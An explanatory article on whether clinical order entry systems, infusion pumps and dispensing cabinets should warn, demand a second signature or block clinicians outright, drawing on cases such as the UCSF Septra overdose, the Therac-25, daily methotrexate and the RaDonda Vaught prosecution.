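# Hard stops and second-signature overrides in clinical software: when a safety system should block a clinician

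## How clinical software warns, blocks and lets clinicians through

Clinicians use an order entry system to order drugs, tests and procedures. In many hospitals it has replaced handwritten orders. The software checks each order as the clinician enters it, for instance against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and against the usual dose range. According to *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a 2020 webinar of the American Medical Informatics Association, 6 to 8% of all clinician-entered orders now generate an alert.

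Designers disagree about what clinical software should do when it detects a possible problem with an order. It can show a warning that the clinician may dismiss, hold the order until a second authorised person approves it, or refuse the order altogether. Clinicians may dismiss a correct warning, but blocking an order may keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

### A tenfold overdose on its way to the patient

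In an invented case, a man who weighs 50 kilograms arrives at hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by lack of insulin. His doctor means to order an insulin infusion at 5 units an hour but types 50.

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, traced six to decimal errors, three in ordering and three in programming the infusion pump. Five of the six resulted in ten times the intended rate. In one, the order for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, was for 0.03 millilitres an hour, but the pump ran at 0.3.

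PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety website, divides the path of a drug into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Transcribing happens mainly in paper systems, where a clerk or pharmacist has to read and interpret the prescription. A mistake at any step counts as a medication error, so a doctor who enters a wrong order has made one even if somebody catches it before the drug leaves the pharmacy.

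The order entry system offers the earliest chance to catch an error, and in one respect the best, because the doctor is still at the screen and knows what she meant to type. If the order gets through, it goes to the pharmacy, where, as *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* describes, staff confirm that the dose is within guidelines and look for allergies and harmful interactions. The automated dispensing cabinet, a locked drug store on the ward, releases the drug to the nurse only after this check. Hospitals make an exception for emergencies that cannot wait for a pharmacist, and some smaller hospitals have no pharmacist at night. This exception is also called an "override", though the nurse who uses it is skipping a check that has not yet taken place.

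At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The scan is good at catching the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it doesn't protect this man because it compares the drug with the order, and the order is wrong.

The infusion pump is the last checkpoint. Many hospitals use "smart" pumps, which hold a library of drugs with dose limits for each. *Infusion Pumps* (2020), a chapter in a report by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that 44% of American hospitals used them in 2007 and 72.9% in 2013. If the nurse enters 50 units an hour and the library's upper limit is lower, the pump will either warn her or refuse to start until she enters a different dose. Some attempts to exceed these limits are gross errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* counted 160 attempts between 2014 and 2016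 to exceed a pump's absolute maximum. Staff had programmed some high-risk drugs, including insulin and morphine, at 5 to 24 times that maximum.

Patient Safety Authority's *Medication — Technology* describes errors at the prescribing stage as less likely to cause harm, since people further along can intercept them, but adds that some pass through every stage. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues followed children having chemotherapy at one Mexican hospital and found that staff intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors. Of the wrong-dose errors, 94.8% continued through the system. Leukaemia patients at one hospital cannot represent hospitals in general, but these results are reason enough not to rely on later stages to catch prescribing errors.

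### What the prescriber sees

Go back to the doctor at her screen, about to sign for 50 units an hour.

A soft stop is any warning that the clinician can dismiss alone, with or without giving a reason. In this case, a window opens with a warning that the dose is above the usual maximum. She can change the order or continue, perhaps after picking a reason from a list. Continuing is an override, which means going ahead with an order despite a warning or a block. Researchers call an override appropriate when experts who later review the case judge it clinically right, and they would not judge hers to be.

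A clinician may well click through a warning. PSNet's primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes how clinicians become desensitised when they see very many alerts, most of them clinically unimportant, and come to ignore the critical ones as well. This decline in attention is called alert fatigue. The primer mentions a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts".

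Some soft stops require more than a click. In a children's order entry system described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, a prescriber who exceeds the dose limits has to type the dose again. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the dose. Retyping "50" might well make our doctor pause. It is still a soft stop, since she can get past it on her own.

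With a second-signature override, also called a dual-signature override, the clinician cannot proceed alone. The screen displays a notice that the order needs approval from, for example, a senior physician or a pharmacist, and the software holds the order until one of them approves it. A pharmacist would normally review the order later anyway, so the extra signature is useful only if the approver reviews it earlier or more carefully than in routine verification.

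How the second person does the check matters a great deal. In an independent double check, the second person works from the original order without being told the first person's answer. An approver who opens the record, sees a weight of 50 kilograms and calculates the rate again will get about 5 units an hour. In a primed double check, the first person tells the second what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) uses "primed" in the same way, for checks in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. The paperwork will not show which kind took place because, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, a documented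 check need not have been independent.

Even an independent check can miss an error if it checks the wrong thing. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* separates accuracy checks, which compare a medicine with its documentation, from the clinical check of whether the treatment is safe. A colleague who confirms that the pump matches the order has checked accuracy, but will miss the overdose unless they also ask whether 50 units an hour suits this patient.

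An absolute hard stop leaves the doctor one option on the screen, which is to go back and change the order. Nobody, however senior, can lift the block from within the ordering process. The term "hard stop" on its own covers both absolute blocks and those that a second signature can lift. An absolute hard stop is similar to what engineers call an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action until a stated safety condition holds, such as the one that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open.

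For the man with ketoacidosis, this is the safest of the three designs. But suppose the next patient also weighs 50 kilograms and has overdosed on a calcium channel blocker, a drug for the heart and blood pressure. Doctors treat that poisoning with insulin at very high rates, and 50 units an hour is an ordinary starting point. A block that checks only the rate stops this order too. The staff then have to find a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the work done. Any kind of rule can lead to workarounds. AHRQ cites observations in English hospitals where staff gave patients fluids that nobody had yet prescribed, because no doctor was available.

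### How a checker decides, and its two mistakes

All three designs rely on a checker, the part of the software that determines whether an order looks dangerous. Most checkers in the studies cited here apply fixed rules. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes software at two hospitals in Riyadh that links the patient's record and medication list with a medical knowledge base. Some of the rules came with the product, and the hospitals' clinical pharmacists adapted others to local practice.

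The rule can be simple arithmetic. *OntoPharma*, a dose checker built in Spain, multiplies dose by frequency to get a daily total. If an ingredient's maximum does not depend on the route of administration, it adds up all the doses of that ingredient and compares the sum with the maximum.

 It leaves out medicines prescribed "as needed", so a patient could pass the daily limit on such doses without setting off an alert.

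A checker can also be a statistical model, which scores how unusual an order is compared with past orders, or a language model, which reads the order and the clinical notes and assesses the order. Any type of checker can mistakenly pass a harmful order or stop a correct one. A table of invented counts for 10,000 orders shows how to measure both errors.

| | Harmful orders | Right orders | Total |
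|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 594 | 684 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,306 | 9,316 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful orders that the checker flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of right orders that it leaves alone, here 9,306 of 9,900, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged orders that are harmful, here 90 of 684, or about 13%. It is low even though the other two figures are high, because there are so many more right orders than harmful ones that even with a small rate of false alarms, false alarms outnumber true ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 orders were harmful, the same checker's positive predictive value would fall to about 1.5%.

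The effect of the 594 false alarms depends on the design. With soft stops, clinicians click through 594 warnings, which takes some of their attention. With second signatures, they interrupt colleagues 594 times, and each patient has to wait. With absolute hard stops, 594 patients go without the right order until somebody finds another way to give it.

Positive predictive value varies widely among real checkers. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a systematic review that found low values for alerts in order entry systems. The hard limits on the neonatal pumps did much better. The researchers examined 20 of the 160 blocked attempts and found that 15 (75%) were true discrepancies. The other five may have come from staff running the pump fast to fill its tubing. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about half to nine-tenths.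 A review of blocked doses also can't give the sensitivity, because it leaves out every harmful dose that stayed under the limit.

### One term, several meanings

Anyone comparing studies of hard stops must first check how each study defines the term. Emily Powers and colleagues set out to standardise it in their 2018 systematic review, which was the subject of the AMIA webinar. They define a hard stop as a block that either nobody can override or only a third party can. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, use a similar definition, in which a hard stop prevents the order or lets it continue only after significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist.

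Other sources define a hard stop much more loosely. The Association for Pathology Informatics' *Term list* defines it as an alert that blocks the workflow until the user enters a response. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term in this looser sense. It reports interviews with 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that limits first opioid prescriptions to five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. One prescriber described a flag that asked whether the prescription complied with the law and required a click on yes or no. The paper classes this as a hard stop, but it is a soft stop by the stricter definition because the prescriber can answer it alone. Another prescriber described a system in which "you can't order anything that is outside of the law limits", which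 is a hard stop by either definition. The administrators often mixed up the terms, calling changes "alerts" or "reminders" when in practice they stopped the order.

The term "hard stop" is used inconsistently. Strom and colleagues called the alert they tested in a 2010 trial "nearly hard-stop" in their paper's title, but the PSNet summary calls it a hard stop. On infusion pumps the term has another meaning, because the nurse can clear a hard stop herself by programming a lower dose. In each study, who could get past the alert and what they had to do therefore matter more than the label.

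### Where the three positions part

Supporters of absolute hard stops argue that some orders are so dangerous, and so rarely right, that software should make them impossible. Supporters of soft stops think the clinician should make the final decision, because they know things about the patient that aren't in any checker's data. Those who favour second signatures think a dangerous order shouldn't depend solely on the software or on one clinician.

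Much of the disagreement over when software should block clinicians is about facts. If clinicians are nearly always right when they override a warning, blocks will mostly obstruct good care, and if they are often wrong, warnings are a weak defence. The choice also depends on whether hard stops have made patients safer or delayed their treatment, and whether a second person finds errors or just signs. The checker's accuracy affects all of these, since a block that would be reckless at a positive predictive value of 13% might be sensible at 95%. Aviation and nuclear power have faced the same conflict between operator and safety system for decades, but it is unclear whether their solutions would work on a hospital ward.

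## The case for making some orders impossible

Advocates of absolute hard stops argue that software should refuse only a few orders outright, those that are wrong for every patient or for every patient without a particular diagnosis. A block works even when the clinician is not paying attention, whereas a warning protects the patient only if a clinician reads it, takes it seriously and changes the order. Clinicians are least likely to do all that on a busy shift, when they are probably also more likely to mistype a dose.

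The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, makes this case for orders above a maximum dose in *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*. ECRI, ISMP's parent organisation, takes a similar view of medical devices in *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), arguing that engineering a hazard away is always preferable to training, which can only warn of it. Feldman and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, add that well-designed hard stops have changed unsafe plans more effectively than soft ones.

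### How one tablet became 38

In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco, received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a physician there, later reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The boy had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel inflammation. He had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). His medicines that evening included a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*.

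The error was in the unit. According to EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, the order entry system defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kilograms. The admitting physician meant 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. The software applied the number as 160 milligrams per kilogram and multiplied it by the boy's weight, a little under 39 kilograms, which produced an order for 38½ tablets.

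An overdose alert appeared when the clinician signed the order. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children waiting. She assumed the alert was another irrelevant one and dismissed it.

*The Pharmacist*, from The Digital Doctor, describes how no order at the hospital could go straight from a doctor's electronic signature to the nurse, and how on the children's service a clinical pharmacist had to approve every one. According to the passages from Wachter on the blog Isegoria, this order reached the pharmacist's screen moments after the physician signed it. He also clicked past an alert and approved it.

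The order then went to a dispensing robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot packed 38½ tablets as a single dose. The blog Rough Type comments that a human pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

The nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scan confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research programme, then gave him the tablets, which filled half a cup.

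Just past midnight, the patient complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. By the time a doctor spotted the dose in the record, there was little to do except watch him closely. Staff at the city's poison control centre had never heard of such a large accidental overdose of any antibiotic. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

A block would have stopped the order when the physician signed it or, failing that, when the pharmacist approved it. The robot and the barcode scanner couldn't catch the error after that because both worked from the order. Even at the highest doses of Septra, which doctors use against a severe form of pneumonia, a child of this weight would get about five tablets' worth in a whole day. A simple limit of ten tablets per dose would have blocked the order and left ample room for legitimate ones.

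The accident counts against both rival designs, since the hospital had warnings and a compulsory second approval, and both failed. But one failure doesn't show how often they succeed. Phoenix Children's, a hospital in Arizona, has a dose-range checker that alerts staff to consult a pharmacist or change the dose. The hospital told Fortune's *Brainstorm Health Daily* (2017) that it had seen no overdoses at the prescribing stage since introducing the system. The hospital was reporting its own success, and the result depends on how hard anyone looked for overdoses. Still, it suggests that good dose checking can work well, and that in the San Francisco accident the quality of the alerts may have mattered as much as the freedom to dismiss them.

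### Blocks that medicine already accepts

Anaesthetists have worked with absolute blocks for decades. An anaesthesia machine can mix oxygen with nitrous oxide, and a patient who breathed nitrous oxide alone would soon die. On many machines, a mechanism links the two flow controls. If the anaesthetist turns the oxygen down too far, the nitrous oxide falls with it, which keeps oxygen at or above about a quarter of the mixture. Anaesthetists cannot override this limit by giving a reason or getting a second signature, and few object, because no patient needs gas without oxygen.

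Even this guard cannot prevent every lethal mixture, because it controls the proportions of two flows but cannot detect which gases are in the pipes. If a builder has connected the oxygen outlet to the wrong gas, the guard will maintain a lethal mixture. Anaesthetists therefore also use a separate analyser to measure the oxygen that reaches the patient.

Another kind of block is a connector that fits only the right tube. Many syringes and lines share a screw fitting called the Luer lock, which makes it possible to attach a feeding tube to a vein. Patients have died when liquid food entered their blood this way. Manufacturers now sell fittings called ENFit for feeding tubes and NRFit for lines to the spine and nearby nerves, and neither connects to an intravenous line. These connectors protect only patients in hospitals that have bought them, and ECRI lists their slow adoption in the United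 States among its ten hazards for 2026.

Hospitals can also block an error through the way they package a drug. The cancer drug vincristine is safe only when given into a vein. If it is injected into the spinal fluid, it destroys the nervous system and kills nearly every patient. This happens because the same patient may need another drug by spinal injection, and the two syringes look alike. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024) cites more than 130 reported cases worldwide of vincristine given by the wrong route, despite label warnings that it is fatal if given any way other than into a vein.

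ISMP recommends supplying the drug in a small bag of fluid, 25 millilitres for children and 50 for adults, which is too much liquid to inject into the spine. ISMP knows of no case in which a drug of this family reached the spinal fluid from such a bag. Hospitals do not report every error, so some cases may have been missed, but underreporting alone probably does not explain the difference between bags and syringes.

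Clinicians reasonably objected that a slower infusion from a bag might leak from the vein more often, and vincristine damages any tissue it leaks into. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) cites an Australian study of more than 44,000 doses at 68 cancer centres, which found leaks in 0.03% of doses from syringes and 0.04% from bags. Some hospitals also worried about the drug left in the tubing, about 7 millilitres, which is over a quarter of a child's bag. They solved this by flushing the line with salt water, so the block did create new work, but it prevented far more harm than it caused.

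Of these devices, infusion pumps are the most like an order entry system, because each hospital chooses their limits in software. In the neonatal study, hard limits blocked 160 attempts, and researchers reviewed a few of them. If those few were typical, the limits stopped about 120 wrong doses, though the sample was so small that the number could be anywhere from about 80 to 145. Nurses might have caught some of these errors themselves. But if the pumps had only given a warning, a nurse could have started the infusion with one more button press, even at many times the maximum dose.

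These limits protect patients only when nurses select the drug from the pump's library. On many pumps, a nurse can bypass the limits by skipping the library and entering a rate. ISMP therefore asks hospitals to check every month that staff use the dose-checking software for more than 95% of infusions.

Operating theatres have the greatest need for such limits and often lack them. ECRI warns that hospitals underuse smart pumps and barcode scanning there. A single anaesthetist typically chooses, prepares and gives the drug, so a pump that blocks an extreme dose may be the only check on a mistake.

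### What happened when software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam reached the patient at full strength.

The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly for convenience and had hardware interlocks that could cut the beam. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the makers of the Therac-25 removed many of those interlocks and relied on software for the safety checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients.

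Two of the accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. In both, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within seconds. Because of a timing flaw, the software registered only part of the correction, and the beam came on with the wrong settings. The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing to her. Pauses were common on the Therac-25, and an operator could clear one by pressing a single key. In the first accident she pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

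That pause was a soft stop, and operators had become so used to frequent harmless pauses that they cleared it without thinking. The Therac-20's software had the same flaw, but Leveson and Turner found that the error blew fuses without overdosing anyone, because independent circuits kept the beam off.

In February 1987 the manufacturer announced a set of corrections, including a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner valued the circuit because it works independently, so it protects against many kinds of hardware failure and software error, including undiscovered ones.

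Advocates of hard stops can fairly cite the Therac-25 as a case where a real block protected patients but a dismissible one did not. The case is weaker support for blocks in order entry systems, because those blocks are themselves software. They use the same patient record as the orders they check, so an error in the record can make both the order and the check wrong. Suppose a nurse weighs a child in pounds and enters the number as kilograms. The recorded weight is then more than twice the real one, and a rule that limits the dose per kilogram will allow a double dose. To prevent this error, ISMP tells hospitals to add another small interlock by locking their scales so that they cannot display pounds.

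Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out a situation or handle it wrongly. A hard stop can therefore run exactly as written and still block an order it should allow. The separation between software and backup has not grown stronger since the accidents. In *The Therac-25*, a later retrospective, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

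### Daily methotrexate

The best-developed proposal for a hard stop on a drug order concerns methotrexate tablets. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for some cancers, sometimes daily, and in low doses for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, usually once a week. Because most tablets are taken daily, prescribers, pharmacists and patients have all mistaken the weekly dose for a daily one. A patient with arthritis who takes the weekly dose every day may lose the ability to make blood cells, and some patients have died. ISMP has received reports of these errors since 1996.

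The 2024–2025 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* tells hospitals to make weekly dosing the default for oral methotrexate in the order entry system and to "require a hard stop verification of an appropriate oncologic indication" for daily orders. A daily order should not go through unless the patient has a cancer that calls for it. Where the software cannot do this, staff should query every daily order for a patient with no recorded cancer. Hospitals should also teach patients the weekly schedule before they go home. The 2026 edition still lists accidental daily dosing among the problems it addresses. APhA's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Community Pharmacy* similarly suggests an electronic stop at the cash register, so that a pharmacist has to step in before the patient leaves with the drug.

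The strength of the hospital block depends on how the hospital builds it. If the software looks for a cancer diagnosis in the record and refuses the order without one, the block is an interlock. If the software only requires the doctor to pick a cancer from a list, she can get past it alone with a wrong click, so the block is a soft stop that demands a reason. One hospital told ISMP that its system could not restrict an order by frequency. ISMP suggested removing "daily" from the list of choices, an absolute hard stop that still lets a doctor get daily doses for a cancer patient by contacting the pharmacy.

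*Call to Action* (ISMP, August 2018) describes a death that shows why the details matter. An elderly man with arthritis took methotrexate twice a week at home. On admission, a doctor recorded and ordered it as twice a day. A pharmacist noticed the daily order and told the doctor that hospital rules required a chemotherapy template. The doctor filled it in, but neither he nor the pharmacist checked whether the patient had cancer. A second pharmacist talked to the patient and corrected the order, but not the list of home medicines, and at discharge the doctor copied the error from that list. The man took the drug twice a day at a nursing facility for more than a week and died after returning to hospital.

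The hospital's barrier checked only whether the doctor had used the right form. A rule that checked for a cancer diagnosis would have stopped the order on admission, and it would also have stopped the fatal prescription if it covered discharge prescriptions. It would not have protected another patient in the same article, who misread a correct label and took three tablets a day for five days.

Many hospitals had not adopted the safeguards by then. Among 501 American hospitals that assessed themselves, the average score for methotrexate was 50%, the lowest of 11 high-risk drugs. Software was part of the problem, because some systems displayed daily and weekly orders side by side and hospitals could not remove the daily one.

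### What makes an order a candidate for blocking

Daily methotrexate orders should be blocked for four reasons, which also make a fair test for other orders. The harm from a mistaken order is grave. Almost nobody outside cancer care has a legitimate reason to order the drug daily. The software already has the facts that separate right orders from wrong ones, in this case the frequency and the diagnosis. A doctor who is blocked has a safe alternative, either ordering the weekly dose or calling the pharmacy.

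| Order | Harm if wrong | Legitimate use | Facts the software needs | Alternative when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate tablets, no cancer recorded | Often severe, sometimes fatal | Almost none | Frequency and diagnosis | Weekly dose, or call the pharmacy |
| Vincristine into the spinal fluid | Nearly always fatal | None | Drug and route | Give it into a vein |
| 38 tablets of Septra in one dose | Seizure, stopped breathing | None | Drug and dose | Enter the dose again |
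| Insulin at 50 units an hour for a 50 kg patient | Possibly fatal | Yes, in some poisonings | Reason for treatment | None quick enough in a poisoning |

The insulin order is as dangerous as the others, but it fails the test because doctors treating a poisoned patient may order that rate before anyone has recorded the diagnosis. A block could be reasonable at a much higher rate that no condition requires, but it would miss the tenfold error in the invented case.

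Even ISMP does not ask hospitals to block a dangerous drug that has common and urgent uses. Neuromuscular blockers paralyse the muscles, including those for breathing, and will suffocate a patient who is not on a ventilator. ISMP has received well over 100 reports of staff giving them by accident. One patient died in 2017 after receiving one in place of a sedative. But emergency teams need these drugs within moments to put in a breathing tube, so ISMP instead recommends sealed boxes, storage only where staff need the drug, and a screen on the dispensing cabinet where the user enters the reason for taking it and whether the patient is ventilated. The list of reasons should not include "other", which is too easy to pick without thinking.

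### Do "never" lists stay short?

Critics reply that a list of forbidden orders will grow beyond four or five. Every serious accident produces a demand for a new block, and few managers want to remove an old one and be held responsible for the next death. ISMP's list of best practices partly supports this worry, although most of its entries are not blocks. It had six entries in 2014, and the numbering had reached 22 by 2024–2025, according to ECRI's *Three New Best Practices in the 2024-2025 Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices*.

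But ISMP also retires entries. It had archived several by the 2024–2025 edition, including the advice to remove glacial acetic acid from hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, the 2026–2027 edition has 15 practices, three of them new. A hospital could manage its hard stops the same way, by giving each one an owner and an expiry date that applies unless someone renews it.

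The hospital would need to know what its blocks stop before deciding which ones to keep. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that many systems can record alerts, overrides and the reasons users give. An absolute hard stop produces no overrides, so its log contains only refused orders. A long list of these may mean many errors or many patients who went without the right drug. Someone has to read the records for a sample of the refused orders, as the researchers did with the neonatal pumps. If several of those orders were right, that kind of order was not a "never" order.

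Exceptions are the more serious half of the objection. Rule-writers can build in the ones they foresee, as ISMP does for cancer patients on methotrexate. For the rest, advocates rely on a route outside the ordering screen, usually a phone call to a pharmacist who can enter the order after discussing it. This takes time. An arthritis patient can safely wait a few hours for a weekly tablet, but other patients cannot always wait. In the trial that Penn Medicine describes, a nearly hard stop on combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic delayed treatment that some patients needed. Hospitals that block an order therefore have to staff the alternative route at all hours, including nights and weekends.

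## The case for warning and leaving the last word to the clinician

Whoever writes an absolute hard stop has concluded, perhaps years ahead, that no future patient will need the blocked order. Supporters of soft stops doubt that anyone can know this for more than a handful of orders. They think a doctor or nurse at the bedside, given a good warning, will serve patients better than a rule that allows no exceptions.

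### A sepsis alert and a dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described such a case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

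Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Patients on dialysis have failing kidneys and cannot easily get rid of extra fluid, which may collect in the lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software in this case recommended an action but did not block any. The pressure on Hart came from a protocol and from a colleague who could give him instructions. His story is therefore no evidence against hard stops on dangerous orders, and a block on rapid fluids for dialysis patients would have supported his position. But it does show why someone at the bedside must be free to go against the software, and how advice can turn into an order once a hospital attaches a protocol to it.

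This is one nurse's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. The article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done to her. Doctors do give fluids to some dialysis patients with sepsis, in careful amounts. Hart changed her mind because the woman was on dialysis, which hospitals normally record, so it may also have been in the patient's record. If so, a better alert could have taken it into account.

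Other facts never reach the record. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, gave an example from the hospital's trial of BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers had told nurses it could help them detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe pointed out that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measures. By the time heart rate and breathing change, the patient may be dying. Beebe is a union representative and doubted the device from the start, but the hospital also concluded that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring, and did not adopt it.

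Clinicians don't always have the better information, though. A long record contains more than anyone can read on a busy shift. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language. One doctor reported that it had found information buried in a cancer patient's file that helped a team including six pathologists reach a diagnosis. The argument for deferring to the clinician at the bedside is strongest when the deciding fact is something a person has to see, hear or feel. It is weakest when that fact is in the order itself, as in the San Francisco case, where nobody needed to examine the boy to know that 38 tablets was too many.

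### Why exceptions cluster in the sickest patients

Hospitals set dose limits based on what most patients need, and the patients who need something else are often very ill. Someone who has taken morphine for cancer pain for months may need a dose that would stop another person's breathing. The only antibiotic that still works for a patient with a resistant infection may be one the software warns against. A poisoned patient may need insulin at 50 units an hour.

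A rule can therefore look accurate across a hospital but be wrong far more often in one unit. Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders for a drug, 9,000 on ordinary wards and 1,000 in intensive care. Suppose the dose limit is wrong for one ward order in 1,000 and one intensive care order in 20. Enforcing the limit would wrongly block 9 orders on the wards and 50 in intensive care. The limit is right for 99.4% of all orders, but 85% of its mistakes affect intensive care, where patients are most likely to be harmed by waiting while a doctor phones the pharmacy.

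These figures are invented, and the same reasoning can also support blocks. Very ill patients receive more drugs and more dangerous ones, and they are less likely to survive a mistake. Blocks may therefore both cause and prevent the most harm in intensive care. The balance depends partly on how often clinicians are right when they override and how finely the hospital can adjust its rules. A higher limit for intensive care alone would remove many of the 50 wrong blocks.

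### Responsibility for a decision one cannot make

When a patient is harmed, courts and licensing boards look first at what the doctor or nurse did. Supporters of soft stops argue that clinicians who have to answer for an order must be able to make the final decision about it, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no power to change. Pilots and reactor operators have emergency authority for similar reasons.

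This argument shows that power and responsibility should go together, but a hospital can achieve that by moving both to the people who set the block. Nobody blames an anaesthetist for failing to give a patient pure nitrous oxide, because the machine's designers took that decision away. If a hospital committee blocks daily methotrexate and a patient with an unusual need for it suffers, the committee can answer for the block. In practice, it may be hard to find anyone who will answer for an old rule, while the doctor still has a patient who isn't getting the drug. That is another reason to give each block a named owner, but it does not show that every block is wrong.

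Responsibility also exists largely for the patient's sake, and few patients would accept a higher risk of death so that the right person could be blamed if they died.

Clinicians can only exercise judgement if they know there is something to judge. Someone who dismisses a warning without taking it in has the power to decide but has not used it. The best-known prosecution of a nurse for a drug error depended on this difference.

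### RaDonda Vaught and the cabinet override

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She felt anxious about lying in the machine, so a doctor ordered a sedative, Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping across the unit while training a new colleague, went to the dispensing cabinet to get it.

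KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she typed "VE" there and did not find Versed, because she should have been looking for its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and got vecuronium, a paralysing neuromuscular blocker. A pharmacist had approved the Versed order ten minutes earlier, so she could have taken the right drug without an override.

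Vaught gave the injection and left. Staff later found Murphey unresponsive and without a pulse. They restarted her heart, but she died the next day.

Advisory Board (2022), citing court documents, reports that Vaught bypassed at least five warnings at the cabinet. The top of the vial also carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The drug was a powder that she had to mix, whereas Versed is a liquid. She later told the state nursing board that she had become "complacent", according to WAER's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022).

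Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as a colleague discovered it. Vanderbilt dismissed her and, according to KFF Health News, did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to. The state health department at first decided to take no action against her. It reopened the case after an anonymous tip led to a federal inspection, and the nursing board revoked her licence. The Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the revocation in March 2025 in *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*.

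Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 a jury instead convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction if she met the terms, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

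Overrides seem to have been ordinary at Vanderbilt, although the prosecution presented Vaught's as reckless. "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day," Vaught told the nursing board. She said that a new records system was causing long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse whom the prosecution called, also testified that all the nurses were having delays and could use overrides to deal with them.

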